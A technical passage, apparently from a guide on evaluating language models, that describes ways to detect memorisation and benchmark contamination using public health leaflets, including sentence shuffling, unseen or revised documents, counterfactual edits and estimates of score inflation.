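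*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) provides evidence that sentence order affects perplexity even without memorisation. It shuffles a text's sentences and uses the change in perplexity to judge whether a person or a machine wrote it. It measures perplexity with GPT-Neo, released in 2021. Other models wrote the machine-generated texts for a benchmark published in 2024, so GPT-Neo cannot have memorised them. Shuffling still changed the perplexity of the machine-generated texts, generally by more than it changed that of human writing.

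Their method wrongly labelled about 0.1% of human texts as machine-written and missed about 3% of machine-written ones. Such low error rates would be very unlikely if sentence order had little effect on how the scoring model scored texts it had never processed before.

The result also affects the choice of controls. If a hospital drafted its control leaflets with a chatbot and people wrote the public ones, shuffling may disrupt the controls more and hide real memorisation. In the reverse case, shuffling may falsely indicate memorisation. La Cava and Tagarelli had to calibrate their method separately for each kind of text, such as news, recipes and reviews. Controls for a norovirus leaflet should likewise be short leaflets about illness by similar writers, not clinical protocols.

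### Comparing the drop with control documents

Since every coherent leaflet loses log-probability when shuffled, the useful question is whether the suspect leaflets lose more than the controls. For each leaflet the tester calculates

drop = (log P of the original − average log P of its shuffles) / number of tokens.

Dividing by the number of tokens accounts for differences in length. The tester then averages the drops in each group and subtracts one average from the other.

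Suppose the mean drop is 0.21 per token on the suspect leaflets and 0.15 on the controls, and each mean has a standard error of 0.015. In terms of perplexity, shuffling makes the suspect leaflets about 23% more surprising and the controls about 16%. The difference between the drops is 0.06, and its standard error is

√(0.015² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.021.

Dividing 0.06 by 0.021 gives a z of about 2.8. If the true difference were zero, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 200 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.10.

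The comparison is necessary because the controls' drop of 0.15 is itself ten standard errors above zero. A test without controls would have wrongly indicated memorisation in leaflets that the model had never seen.

The standard errors must be calculated from the variation between leaflets. If drops vary from leaflet to leaflet with a standard deviation of 0.12, a standard error of 0.015 requires 64 leaflets in each group. Ten leaflets with hundreds of shuffles each would not give the same precision.

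A z of 2.8 is good evidence that shuffling affects the two groups differently, but memorisation is only one possible reason. The suspect leaflets may contain more step-by-step instructions, or more sentences that begin with "this" or "it". To check, the tester can repeat the calculation with a second model that cannot have seen either group. If the second model also shows a gap of 0.06, the texts themselves probably explain it. If its gap is close to zero, memorisation becomes more likely, although a weaker model may be less sensitive to order.

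An old model such as GPT-2 can serve as the second model if the leaflets were written after 2019. BioMedLM is another candidate because its PubMed training data contains plenty of medical language but should contain few patient leaflets.

### Shuffling the page in an open-book test

A tester without access to log-probabilities can shuffle the sentences of the page supplied with an open-book question and check whether the answers get worse. This works with any chatbot, but the result is hard to interpret because memorisation could push it in either direction. A model that answers from memory and ignores the page will do just as well when the page is shuffled. But a model that recalls the answer because it recognises the page may do worse, since the shuffled page is harder to recognise.

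A model that relies on the text it is given may lose little accuracy when the sentences are shuffled. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models the whole of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. They repeated the test with the novel shuffled in blocks of four sentences. Accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that the models were following the order of the text they were given and did not need the plot.

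The models may well have trained on this famous novel. If they had relied on a memory of its original order, they should have done worse on the shuffled versions. A tester could similarly shuffle the sentences on a leaflet's page and ask which of two pieces of advice comes first on the shuffled page. A model that gives the published order instead is probably drawing on memory or on what leaflets usually put first. Control leaflets help to tell these two explanations apart. However, success on questions about order doesn't guarantee success on questions about facts, or vice versa.

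For ordinary fact questions, the numbers need care. Suppose a model gets these results, with 400 independent questions behind each percentage:

| | Original page | Shuffled page | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect pages | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| Control pages | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

The drop is twice as large on the suspect pages, which looks like a clear result. But each of the four percentages has its own sampling error, and the standard error of the 4-point difference combines them all:

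√[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 400] ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −3 to +11 points. Shuffling may lower scores much more on the suspect pages than on the controls, or slightly less, so the result is inconclusive. With about 1,300 questions per cell, a 4-point difference would just reach the usual threshold for significance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the tester would need about 2,700 per cell.

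Asking the same questions about the original and shuffled versions of a page is more efficient, because only the answers that change add to the error. Suppose that 10% of answers on the suspect pages go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, while on the control pages the figures are 7% and 3%. The drops are still 8 and 4 points, but the standard error of the difference between them falls to about 2.3 points, which is still too large for a 4-point difference to be convincing. Asking several questions about the same page would increase the error again.

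The scale also matters when the starting scores differ this much. Errors double on the suspect pages, from 8% to 16%, but rise by only a fifth on the controls, from 20% to 24%. If the questions are independent, comparing odds instead of percentage points raises z from 1.1 to 1.9, just short of significance. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Even a significant difference would leave the cause uncertain, because shuffling can separate advice from the sentence that identifies who it applies to. Testing with a counterfactual document provides clearer evidence of the cause.

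### Facts without the order

A model can memorise the facts in a leaflet, and even most of its sentences, without a strong preference for their original order. Shuffling the sentences may then cause no larger a drop on suspect leaflets than on controls, in which case the test will miss the memorisation.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies of a text add to a model's memorisation of it. They generated 100-token passages, made altered versions, and further trained small models on a mix that included both. They then tested how reliably log-probability methods could identify the original passages, and compared the result with that from exact copies. On their measure, a value of 0.5 means that an altered copy adds half as much to memorisation as an exact one.

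| Change to the copy | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Parts moved so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| Blocks of ten tokens moved so that 50% of pairs change order | 0.44 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by a chatbot | 0.13 to 0.34 |

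Putting a copy's ten-token blocks in random order reverses about half of all pairs of blocks on average, but the copy still added nearly half as much as an exact copy. The same blocks scattered separately through the training data added less (0.31), so the model gained something from processing them together, even in the wrong order.

The sentences in the norovirus leaflet average nine or ten words, so reordering them would be a fairly similar change. If posters, surgery websites and council pages all repeat the leaflet's sentences in different orders, a model trained on this text could memorise the sentences without assigning much higher probability to any one order. Completion tests on individual sentences might then detect memorisation that a shuffling test misses.

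Order still affects what the model stores, and a shuffling test would not work otherwise. Changing the order of just 10% of the pairs cut a copy's value nearly in half. The experiments used models with fewer than three billion parameters, and the shuffling results come from only one of them. Larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

Altered copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took passages that appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, an open corpus whose builders had already removed near-identical documents. For each passage, they found on average about 4,000 further versions that differed by no more than 14 token edits. The passages were unusually repetitive, and many probably came from templates, but stock health advice is also unusually repetitive.

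Reworded copies weaken the test further, since models can learn facts from them too, as the Hubble experiments showed.

### Choosing what to shuffle

No published evaluation on health documents appears to have used sentence shuffling to look for memorisation. Researchers have instead asked models to continue the text. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, for example, cut 106 case descriptions after the third sentence and again at the halfway point. Testers therefore have no established figure for how much a model's score should drop when a leaflet it has not seen is shuffled, and they have to settle several details without a health example to follow.

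**Sentences or blocks.** Shuffling single sentences breaks the most links, but many of those links are only grammatical. In the norovirus leaflet, "It spreads easily" belongs after the opening definition, and "during this time" belongs after the 48-hour rule. If the tester keeps each of these pairs together, the eight sentences become six blocks with 720 possible orders. Larger blocks reduce the drop caused by lost coherence, but they leave fewer joins where a memorised order can show. A short leaflet has few joins, so single sentences or pairs are usually more practical than the four-sentence blocks that Pink and colleagues used on a novel.

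Replacing a pronoun with its noun, such as "it" with "norovirus", makes a sentence easier to move but also changes wording the model may have stored. It is better to keep the pronoun and move the sentence together with the one before it.

If shuffling puts a sentence about handwashing under the heading "When to call a doctor", any model will give it a low probability, whether or not it was trained on the leaflet. La Cava and Tagarelli avoid some of this problem by shuffling sentences within each paragraph and leaving the paragraphs in place. A tester can do the same within each headed section, or remove the headings from both groups of leaflets. Step numbers, dates and words such as "finally" reveal the original order, so it is best to leave out passages that depend on them.

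Bulleted lists in a leaflet, such as symptoms or people at higher risk, come closer to exchangeability than running text because their items may have no necessary order. A list of six items has 720 possible orders. A model's preference for the published order is better evidence of memorisation in a list than in running text, but the test still needs controls because writers often put common symptoms first and health agencies copy one another's lists.

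About 25 shuffles per leaflet is a sensible starting point, because more than this added little in the tests on question files. Extra shuffles make each leaflet's average more precise but don't reduce the differences between leaflets, which usually matter more. With 64 suspect leaflets and 64 controls, 25 shuffles plus the original means scoring 3,328 short texts. A tester with time to score more would gain more from adding leaflets than from adding shuffles.

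The tester should settle all of these choices before looking at the suspect leaflets and apply them identically to the controls. Otherwise the tester can easily keep changing the block size until a difference appears.

To check that the test can detect memorisation at all, the tester can also take a model with downloadable weights, train it further on half of the control leaflets in their original order, and repeat the shuffling. The drop should grow on that half and stay about the same on the rest. Success doesn't prove that the test would detect exposure from the main round of training, but if the test fails even on leaflets the model has just trained on, finding no difference on the public leaflets is very weak evidence against memorisation.

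## Using unseen, revised or altered documents

A test builder can avoid much of the checking described in the last two sections by using material the model cannot recall. This material can come from documents that were never on the open web, advice that an agency issued or changed after the training cut-off, or real documents in which the test builder has altered a fact. Private documents are hard to obtain, and they stop protecting against recall once someone releases them. New advice is unseen only until developers train the next model. Altered documents contain false health advice, which the test builder must keep under control.

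### Documents behind a login

From 2017 to 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) ran online courses on subjects such as Ebola, vaccination and infection control. Learners had to log in to read them, so ordinary web crawlers could not collect the text. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) turned the courses into a translation test. With WHO's permission, a program enrolled in each course, saved the pages and matched the English pages with their professional translations. This produced 2,978 parallel documents (the same text in English and another language) and 26,824 matched sentences. They cover more than 20 languages, including nine for which little training text exists.

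To check that the login had kept the course text off the public web, the researchers searched Google and two web corpora, C4 and MADLAD, for sentences from the courses. They found only the public course descriptions, which are not in the test. C4 is older than the COVID-19 courses, so searching it adds little evidence about them. Some of the English sentences may have near-copies in WHO's public guidance, but this matters less in a translation test, where the answer is the translated text.

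The main comparison used one course on hand hygiene and scored translations with ChrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with the reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across eight languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.32 and NLLB-54B, a dedicated translation model, averaged 50.52. DeepSeek-V3 (49.38) and Gemma 3 (48.01) scored slightly lower than NLLB.

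Gemini's lead depended on receiving the whole document, and when it translated one sentence at a time, it was within 1.5 points of NLLB. On a public test, this could be because a whole page gives a model more context or because it makes a memorised page easier to recognise. Context is much more likely to be the explanation here because the OpenWHO text is behind a login. Gemini also led NLLB on a public test, by 7.66 points on fiction and 1.24 on news. Its lead of about 4.8 points on OpenWHO falls between these, so there is no sign that Gemini needs familiar text to outperform NLLB, although the languages differ.

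Anyone can now download OpenWHO, with each reference translation next to its source. A model trained since the release may therefore have item contamination, and the old login does not prevent this. The licence forbids commercial use, but a crawler can still collect the files. A test builder who wants the protection to last longer can release some courses and hold back others entirely.

### Finding control documents

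Private and recent documents can also serve as the controls that completion, recognition and shuffling tests need.

| Source of controls | Why the model is unlikely to have seen them | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflets on a hospital's staff intranet | Crawlers cannot log in | Staff may have copied sentences from public pages |
| Drafts an agency has not yet published | Nobody outside the agency has the text | The agency must agree, and the protection ends on publication |
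| Leaflets published after the training cut-off | Training data collection had ended | Many of the sentences may be older than the leaflet |
| New leaflets the tester commissions | They did not exist | They cost money, and their style may differ from the agency's |

Whatever the source, the controls need the same web search as the test documents.

Unlike everything else in the table, unpublished drafts work even when the model can search the web. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes such a test with Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the German-speaking cancer medicine societies. Its experts began revising a lymphoma guideline in February 2024 and kept the drafts on internal servers until publication in October 2025. In August 2025, researchers asked two models with live web search to propose updates to the 2021 version, then compared the proposals with the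 official revision when it came out.

A health agency could lend its draft leaflets in the same way for a few weeks before publication. For a test of wording, though, the tester would have to remove every sentence kept from the previous edition.

### Testing only what changed

A recent revision date says little about whether the advice is new, as PubHealthBench's updated documents showed. The tester needs an archived copy from before the training cut-off and the current page, and can then work through them sentence by sentence:

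1. Remove the sentences that are identical in both versions.
2. Pair each remaining sentence with its closest counterpart and label it as reworded, changed, added or removed.
3. Keep only the differences that would make a reader act differently.
4. Check whether another organisation had already published the new advice before the cut-off.
5. Write a question with one answer under the old advice and another under the new, and name the publisher and date in it.

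The 48-hour rule in the NHS pages on norovirus would fail the first step. The advice on fruit juice, which the NHS has reversed, would pass the third step but fail the fourth for any model with a training cut-off in 2025 or later. It could still show whether such a model gives the old advice instead of the new.

A tester with fifty short leaflets can read every pair of versions, but with hundreds of documents a language model can do the comparison. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, had GPT-5 compare 379 pairs of clinical guideline versions, and it listed 1,849 possible changes in advice. In a second pass, GPT-5 checked each change against both full texts. It kept a change only if each version contained the advice attributed to it, both pieces of advice concerned the same clinical point, and the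 difference was real and not just stylistic. This left 1,709 changes. Because GPT-5 did both jobs, some of its mistakes could have passed both stages.

Of the 1,709 changes, 541 were additions. Added advice can show whether a model knows something new, but it cannot reveal outdated knowledge, because there was no earlier advice to repeat. Outdated knowledge can show up when a guideline removes advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a European urology guideline that dropped its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A model that still cites the guideline to recommend the drug for that cancer is relying on an old version.

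Models can sometimes give new advice without having the document that contains it. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases, days after WHO replaced its 2015 guidelines with new ones in 2024. The researchers wrote the cases so that the two editions recommended different treatment. GPT-4's recommendations were 91% consistent with the new edition when it had the document and 51% when it did not. Specialists often discuss a change for years before WHO adopts it, so some of the new advice may have been in the training data.

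Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, so testers should not expect a sudden drop in scores at the cut-off. They suggest that older guidelines have had more time to be cited and copied. If so, a model may have had little more exposure to a leaflet from just before the cut-off than to one from just after it, and comparing the two would understate the effect of exposure.

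Testers can also hold the document constant and compare models trained before and after its publication. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, did this with survey results from 125 countries. Claude 3 Haiku, whose training data ended six months before the results came out, had an average error of 7.3 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, trained afterwards, had an error of 8.3 points, whereas memorisation would be expected to lower the later model's error. However, newer models differ in much more than the documents they have seen, so a better score from the later model would have been hard to interpret.

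### When an outdated answer shows recall

If an agency changes its advice and a model that has not been given the document repeats the old version, the model probably learned it in training, but the tester first has to rule out guessing. Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changed guideline advice, each with the current answer, the superseded answer, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the superseded answer 15.1%, and the two plausible wrong answers a combined 2.9%.

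If a model only guessed when it didn't know the answer, it would choose the superseded answer about as often as either wrong one, or roughly 1.4% of the time. GPT-5 chose it about ten times as often, and for Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was between three and four. Part of the gap may arise because old advice sounds more sensible than an invented alternative, but a tenfold difference is good evidence of recall.

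The share of outdated answers means much less without other wrong answers to compare it with. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions on which a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of research, had changed its verdict. The models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and gave the outdated label 32% to 41% of the time. The researchers describe this as reliance on outdated knowledge, but picking labels at random would give the outdated one about 33% of the time.

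A cautious model is also more likely to match the outdated labels than the current ones. "Not enough information" was the outdated label for 237 of the 512 questions and is the current label for only 160. A model that always chose it would appear outdated on 46% of the questions, even with no medical knowledge.

The more convincing evidence in the study is that models cited specific Cochrane reviews, many of them a decade old, in their explanations. Vladika and colleagues also searched the training corpus of OLMo 2, one of the models they tested, and found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of recent ones. This plausibly explains why a model would give old conclusions even when it has trained on the new ones too.

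A model's caution can look like outdated knowledge in free-text answers as well. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared answers from 35 models with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force. Most mismatches arose because the models avoided a definite recommendation. Testers should therefore count an answer as outdated only if it states the old advice, and put answers such as "ask your doctor" in a separate category.

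In an open-book test, the old advice must also stay out of the prompt. Zeng and colleagues gave models both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Most of this shortfall may not involve memory, since an answer could be incomplete because it left out a condition. Even an answer that kept the old advice could have copied it from the prompt.

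These studies used clinical guidelines and research reviews. Patient leaflets may give different results because they leave out much of the detail that changes when guidelines are revised.

### When the official advice is disputed

Date-based tests normally treat the newest official page as correct, an assumption that failed on 19 November 2025, when CDC changed a vaccine safety page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based (The Transmitter, *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*). A spokesman for the US health department defended the change as "gold standard, evidence-based science" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

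The research supports the earlier wording. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* cites 40 high-quality studies, covering 5.6 million people, that found no link between vaccines and autism. *Dozens of medical groups denounce CDC’s new statements on vaccines and autism* (Southwick, 2025) reports that more than 60 medical organisations objected to the new page.

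A test that scored models against CDC's latest page would mark "vaccines do not cause autism" as outdated advice. The tester would also have trouble explaining why a model gave that answer, because it might be recalling CDC's old page or any of the studies, or its developer might have trained it to reject vaccine myths. Changes like this are unsuitable for measuring recall, so testers should use revisions that nobody seriously disputes.

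The problem extends beyond one page. The Center for Global Development describes how CDC stopped recommending several childhood vaccines universally and instead left parents and clinicians to decide together. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the medicine's safety debate, finds that US government warnings in September 2025 contradicted the scientific evidence. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that some paediatricians no longer send families to CDC and are writing their own guidance. A question about American vaccines may now have different answers depending on whose advice is used.

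An open-book test needs to score how accurately a model follows the page separately from whether its advice is good. According to Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the US government's chatbot America.gov, launched in September 2026, promises "simple answers only from official government sources" and cites CDC in its health answers. If it repeated CDC's autism page accurately, it would pass a reading test but still mislead a parent.

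### Reversing the results of 250 cancer trials

Altered documents directly test whether a model answers from the text or from memorised training data. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) applied this test to abstracts of 250 randomised cancer trials, published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Three models classified each trial by whether it had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. Of the 250 trials, 146 had met theirs, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time.

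The models answered under five conditions. Two conditions supplied less text, and two used an abstract edited to reverse the result.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
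| Reversed version plus the real DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The figures are accuracies. In the last two rows, the correct answer is the reversed one.

A title can hint at a trial's result, so the title-only scores could reflect those hints as well as recall. Given DOIs, which don't indicate whether a drug worked, all three models still did somewhat better than guessing. Averaging each model's accuracy on positive trials with its accuracy on negative trials gives 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Memory of particular trials could explain this, but DOIs also identify the publisher and often the journal, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials to distinguish these explanations. Powdthavee and Geiger made a similar swap with country names in their survey, and the models' predictions hardly changed, which was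 evidence against recall from the names.

The clearest result comes from the reversed abstracts, where the models followed the edited text for 96% to 99% of the trials, although the real abstracts had been public for years and were probably in their training data. A model that relied on its memory of the real trials would have got most of them wrong. So exposure to a source in training does not in itself invalidate an open-book score, because current models usually use the answer in the document when it is stated plainly.

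Adding the real DOI lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude. Windisch interprets this as a small influence of memory. However, one point is only two or three trials, and the models ran on default settings, under which answers can vary between runs.

The edits were also hard to miss. Every altered abstract had changes in both its results and its conclusions, and there were only two possible answers. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the reversed abstracts than on the originals, perhaps because the editing made some outcomes clearer. A model could more easily overlook a change in a leaflet, which may mention its key figure only once among a dozen sentences of familiar advice.

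### Changing 48 hours to 72

Only one sentence in the norovirus leaflet needs to change, to "Stay at home until 72 hours after your symptoms stop." The next sentence, "Do not cook for anyone else during this time", still makes sense. The question is still "According to this leaflet, when can a person who has had norovirus go back to work?"

There is a trap elsewhere in the leaflet, which says that most people feel better "within three days". A model that answers "three days" may have converted 72 hours correctly or picked up the wrong sentence. The simplest solution is to delete the sentence about recovery from both the original and the altered version. The tester can then sort the answers into three groups:

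| Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "72 hours after symptoms stop" or "three days after" | Page |
| "The leaflet says 72 hours, but UK advice is normally 48" | Page, with the correction noted |
| "48 hours" or "two days" | Memory |
| "Between 48 and 72 hours" | Other |
| "24 hours", or no definite answer | Other |

The second answer is arguably the best one for a real patient, so a test that penalised it would reward the wrong behaviour. The wording of the question also matters, because a model asked "When can I go back to work?" with no mention of the leaflet might reasonably give the official advice it learned in training.

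The new figure should be believable, because a model may treat "480 hours" as a typing error and correct it. It should also not match the advice given somewhere else. Changing 48 to 24 would be a mistake, since Western Australia advises 24 hours for most people, and a model could produce that figure from memory.

Suppose a tester alters one fact in each of 100 leaflets, and 88 of the model's answers match the altered page, 9 match the original fact and 3 match neither. If the model gave only 60 of the original facts correctly in a closed-book test, only those 60 leaflets can show whether it answers from the page or from memory. If all 9 answers that matched the original came from those 60 leaflets, the model answered from memory in 15% of the cases where it could have done so. Unaltered leaflets would not have revealed this, because an answer from memory would also have matched the page.

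Because the 48-hour rule is on so many other pages, an answer from memory is not evidence that the model has seen this leaflet. To test whether it has seen one document, the tester would have to change a fact that appears only there, such as a local clinic's opening hours.

Removing the answer from the leaflet is a useful second check and creates no false advice. The tester deletes the 48-hour sentence and the one about cooking, then asks the same question. The model should reply that the leaflet does not contain the answer. If it replies "48 hours" and attributes this to the leaflet, it has supplied the figure from its training. Deleting the answer is easier than preparing a convincing alteration, but it tests something slightly different, since a model might fill a gap from memory and still follow a page that contradicts what it remembers.

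### Keeping altered advice out of circulation

The edited cancer abstracts are in a public GitHub repository alongside the originals, so other researchers can check the edits. But a crawler could also collect them. A later model trained on them might learn that a failed treatment had worked, and the test would be spoiled for that model because it had already seen the reversed results.

Researchers can share a counterfactual test more safely by publishing the list of edits and a short program that applies them to the official pages. Others can then rebuild the altered leaflets without anyone posting them. If the test's creators have to share the full texts, a password-protected archive will keep out ordinary crawlers.

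Every stored copy of an altered document should carry a warning such as "Altered for testing. Do not follow this advice." The test program can remove the warning just before sending the text to the model, which may answer differently if it reads the warning. Removing the agency's logo and contact details from these copies also helps. As with held-back questions, the provider's terms should rule out training on the text.

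The choice of edit also matters, because an altered copy could still reach the public despite these precautions. A family that follows a leaflet changed from 48 hours to 72 loses an extra day of work or school. If the tester had changed 48 hours to 12, following the leaflet could spread the virus, and an altered medicine dose could do far more harm.

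## Estimating how much the score is inflated

A corpus search or a memorisation test can show that a model trained on a leaflet, but not how many points the leaflet added to the model's score, because the model may have learned the same advice from other pages. Singh and colleagues found that up to about half of the questions in COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, overlapped with the training data, but they found no measurable gain in score. On Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they estimated that overlap had added about 25 points to the score of the largest Llama 1 model.

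Evidence that a model was exposed to a document can be unmistakable even when the effect of that exposure is tiny. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers added 4,832 documents to a model's training data, once each, and compared each with a partner document they had left out. The added document gained more log-probability than its partner in 85% of the pairs. But the average difference was 0.022 per token, which would raise a token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.51 and might not change any of the model's answers.

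### The simple estimate

Suppose a search has divided the questions in a test into exposed and unexposed ones. Let c be the exposed share, Aₑ the model's accuracy on the exposed questions and Aᵤ its accuracy on the rest. The overall score is

S = c·Aₑ + (1 − c)·Aᵤ.

If the model had seen none of the material, and if the two groups are equally hard, it would have scored Aᵤ on both. The inflation is therefore

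S − Aᵤ = c(Aₑ − Aᵤ).

With c = 0.3 and accuracies of 92% on contaminated questions and 80% on clean ones, the overall score is 83.6% and the inflation is 0.3 × (92 − 80) = 3.6 points. Singh and colleagues call this quantity the estimated performance gain.

### Correcting for difficulty

The two groups often differ in difficulty. In a test on public health advice, the exposed questions may come from popular NHS pages and the unexposed ones from an obscure protocol on chemical spills. A model that had seen neither source would probably still do better on the exposed questions.

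Such a model can serve as a reference. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Exposed questions | Unexposed questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Reference model that saw neither set | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

The reference model's gap of 4 points can only come from difficulty, so the tester subtracts it:

0.3 × (12 − 4) = 2.4 points.

Without exposure, the model under test would have scored about 81.2%. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, the estimated inflation of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4.4 points.

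*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a weaker check that needs no reference model. The researchers removed the flagged questions from three spoken quiz tests and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing the same number of random questions. They found a significant difference for one training mix on one test and concluded that contamination had no major effect overall. This check shows whether a drop is larger than expected by chance, but it doesn't control for difficulty, and the flagged questions may be easier than random ones.

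### What the estimate depends on

**The search has to sort the questions correctly.** If it finds only half of the exposed questions in the example, c falls to 0.15 and the other half are counted as "unexposed", which raises that group's accuracy. The corrected estimate drops from 2.4 points to 1.0. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in real data. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, raising the minimum match from eight tokens to ten cut the share of questions with any match from 67.9% to 33.8%. With matches of ten tokens or more, the estimated gain for the largest Llama 1 model never exceeded about 4 points, while their preferred setting put it at 10 or more. However, they chose the settings that showed the clearest gain, and they acknowledge that this can favour methods that simply flag easy questions.

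**The reference model has to be about as capable as the model under test.** If a weaker one scores 60% on the exposed questions and 50% on the rest, subtracting its 10-point gap gives an estimated inflation of only 0.6 points. If the tester compares odds instead, the model under test would be expected to get 85.7% on the exposed questions without exposure, and the estimate rises to 1.9 points. It isn't obvious whether percentage points or odds are the right scale, but the two agree when the reference model matches the tested model on unexposed questions, as in the table.

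**Exposure to some questions must not help with the others.** This assumption is the most likely to fail with item contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on half of the questions in the reasoning test MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. A tester who compared the two halves would find no gap and report no inflation. Comparisons with held-back questions have the same weakness, because training on the public questions may also raise the score on the private ones.

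**The estimate needs an unexposed group.** A test built entirely on well-known NHS pages may have none, since c is close to 1, so the unexposed questions must come from control documents. If the 92% and 80% in the table were scores on public leaflets and unseen controls, the corrected inflation would be the full 8 points.

A reference model is also hard to find for such a test, because any capable model has probably trained on NHS pages. For open-book questions, people can be used instead. If readers given the pages score 84% on the public leaflets and 80% on the controls, the public leaflets are probably a little easier. This comparison doesn't work for closed-book questions, because people have heard the public advice too.

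### Planting test sentences in training data

All of these estimates compare questions whose exposure was not randomised. Researchers who control the training data can measure the effect of exposure directly by adding or removing test material.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that removing training documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test question changed accuracy by no more than it normally varies between training runs. Reworded copies may have remained in the training data.

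The largest experiment with added material used translation. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They measured the effect mainly in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The formula is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

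where p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to four. B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

Suppose the reference is "Stay at home until 48 hours after your symptoms stop" and a model translates the Spanish leaflet as "Stay at home for 48 hours after your symptoms stop". The shares of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, which gives a BLEU of 66. Testers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test. The translation is good but loses 34 points for one word. A model that has memorised the reference can therefore gain many points without translating any better.

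Kocyigit and colleagues first searched their training data for the test sentences and dropped about 10% of them from the tests because they were already there. They then trained a clean baseline model. For each experiment they went back to a saved stage of that model and continued training on the same data, with test sentences from a 2023 translation competition swapped in. They varied three things:

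- **Content:** the source text alone, the reference translation alone, or both together in the format of the test.
- **Timing:** at 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread evenly between 30% and 90%.
- **Repetition:** 1, 10 or 100 copies.

Contamination with both the source and the reference consistently inflated scores, by up to about 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one. The average effect was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Contamination with only one of them had small and inconsistent effects.

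Training on good translations might also have made the models better at translating in general. To check, the researchers tested them on sentences from the 2024 competition, which they had not added to the training data. When the training data included both the source sentences and their translations, the gain was up to 26 points larger on the 2023 sentences than on the 2024 ones, but the difference was negligible when it included only one of the two.

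Timing made a large difference. In one German-to-English case with 100 copies, BLEU spiked at about 70 right after the model trained on the sentences, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 or so training steps. Sentences added late affected the final score more than those added early, but spreading them throughout training affected it most. Copies of a leaflet scattered across the web would reach a model in roughly this way. More copies of the full pairs generally inflated the score more, although for some languages the effect rose and then fell. Extra copies of one side alone made little difference.

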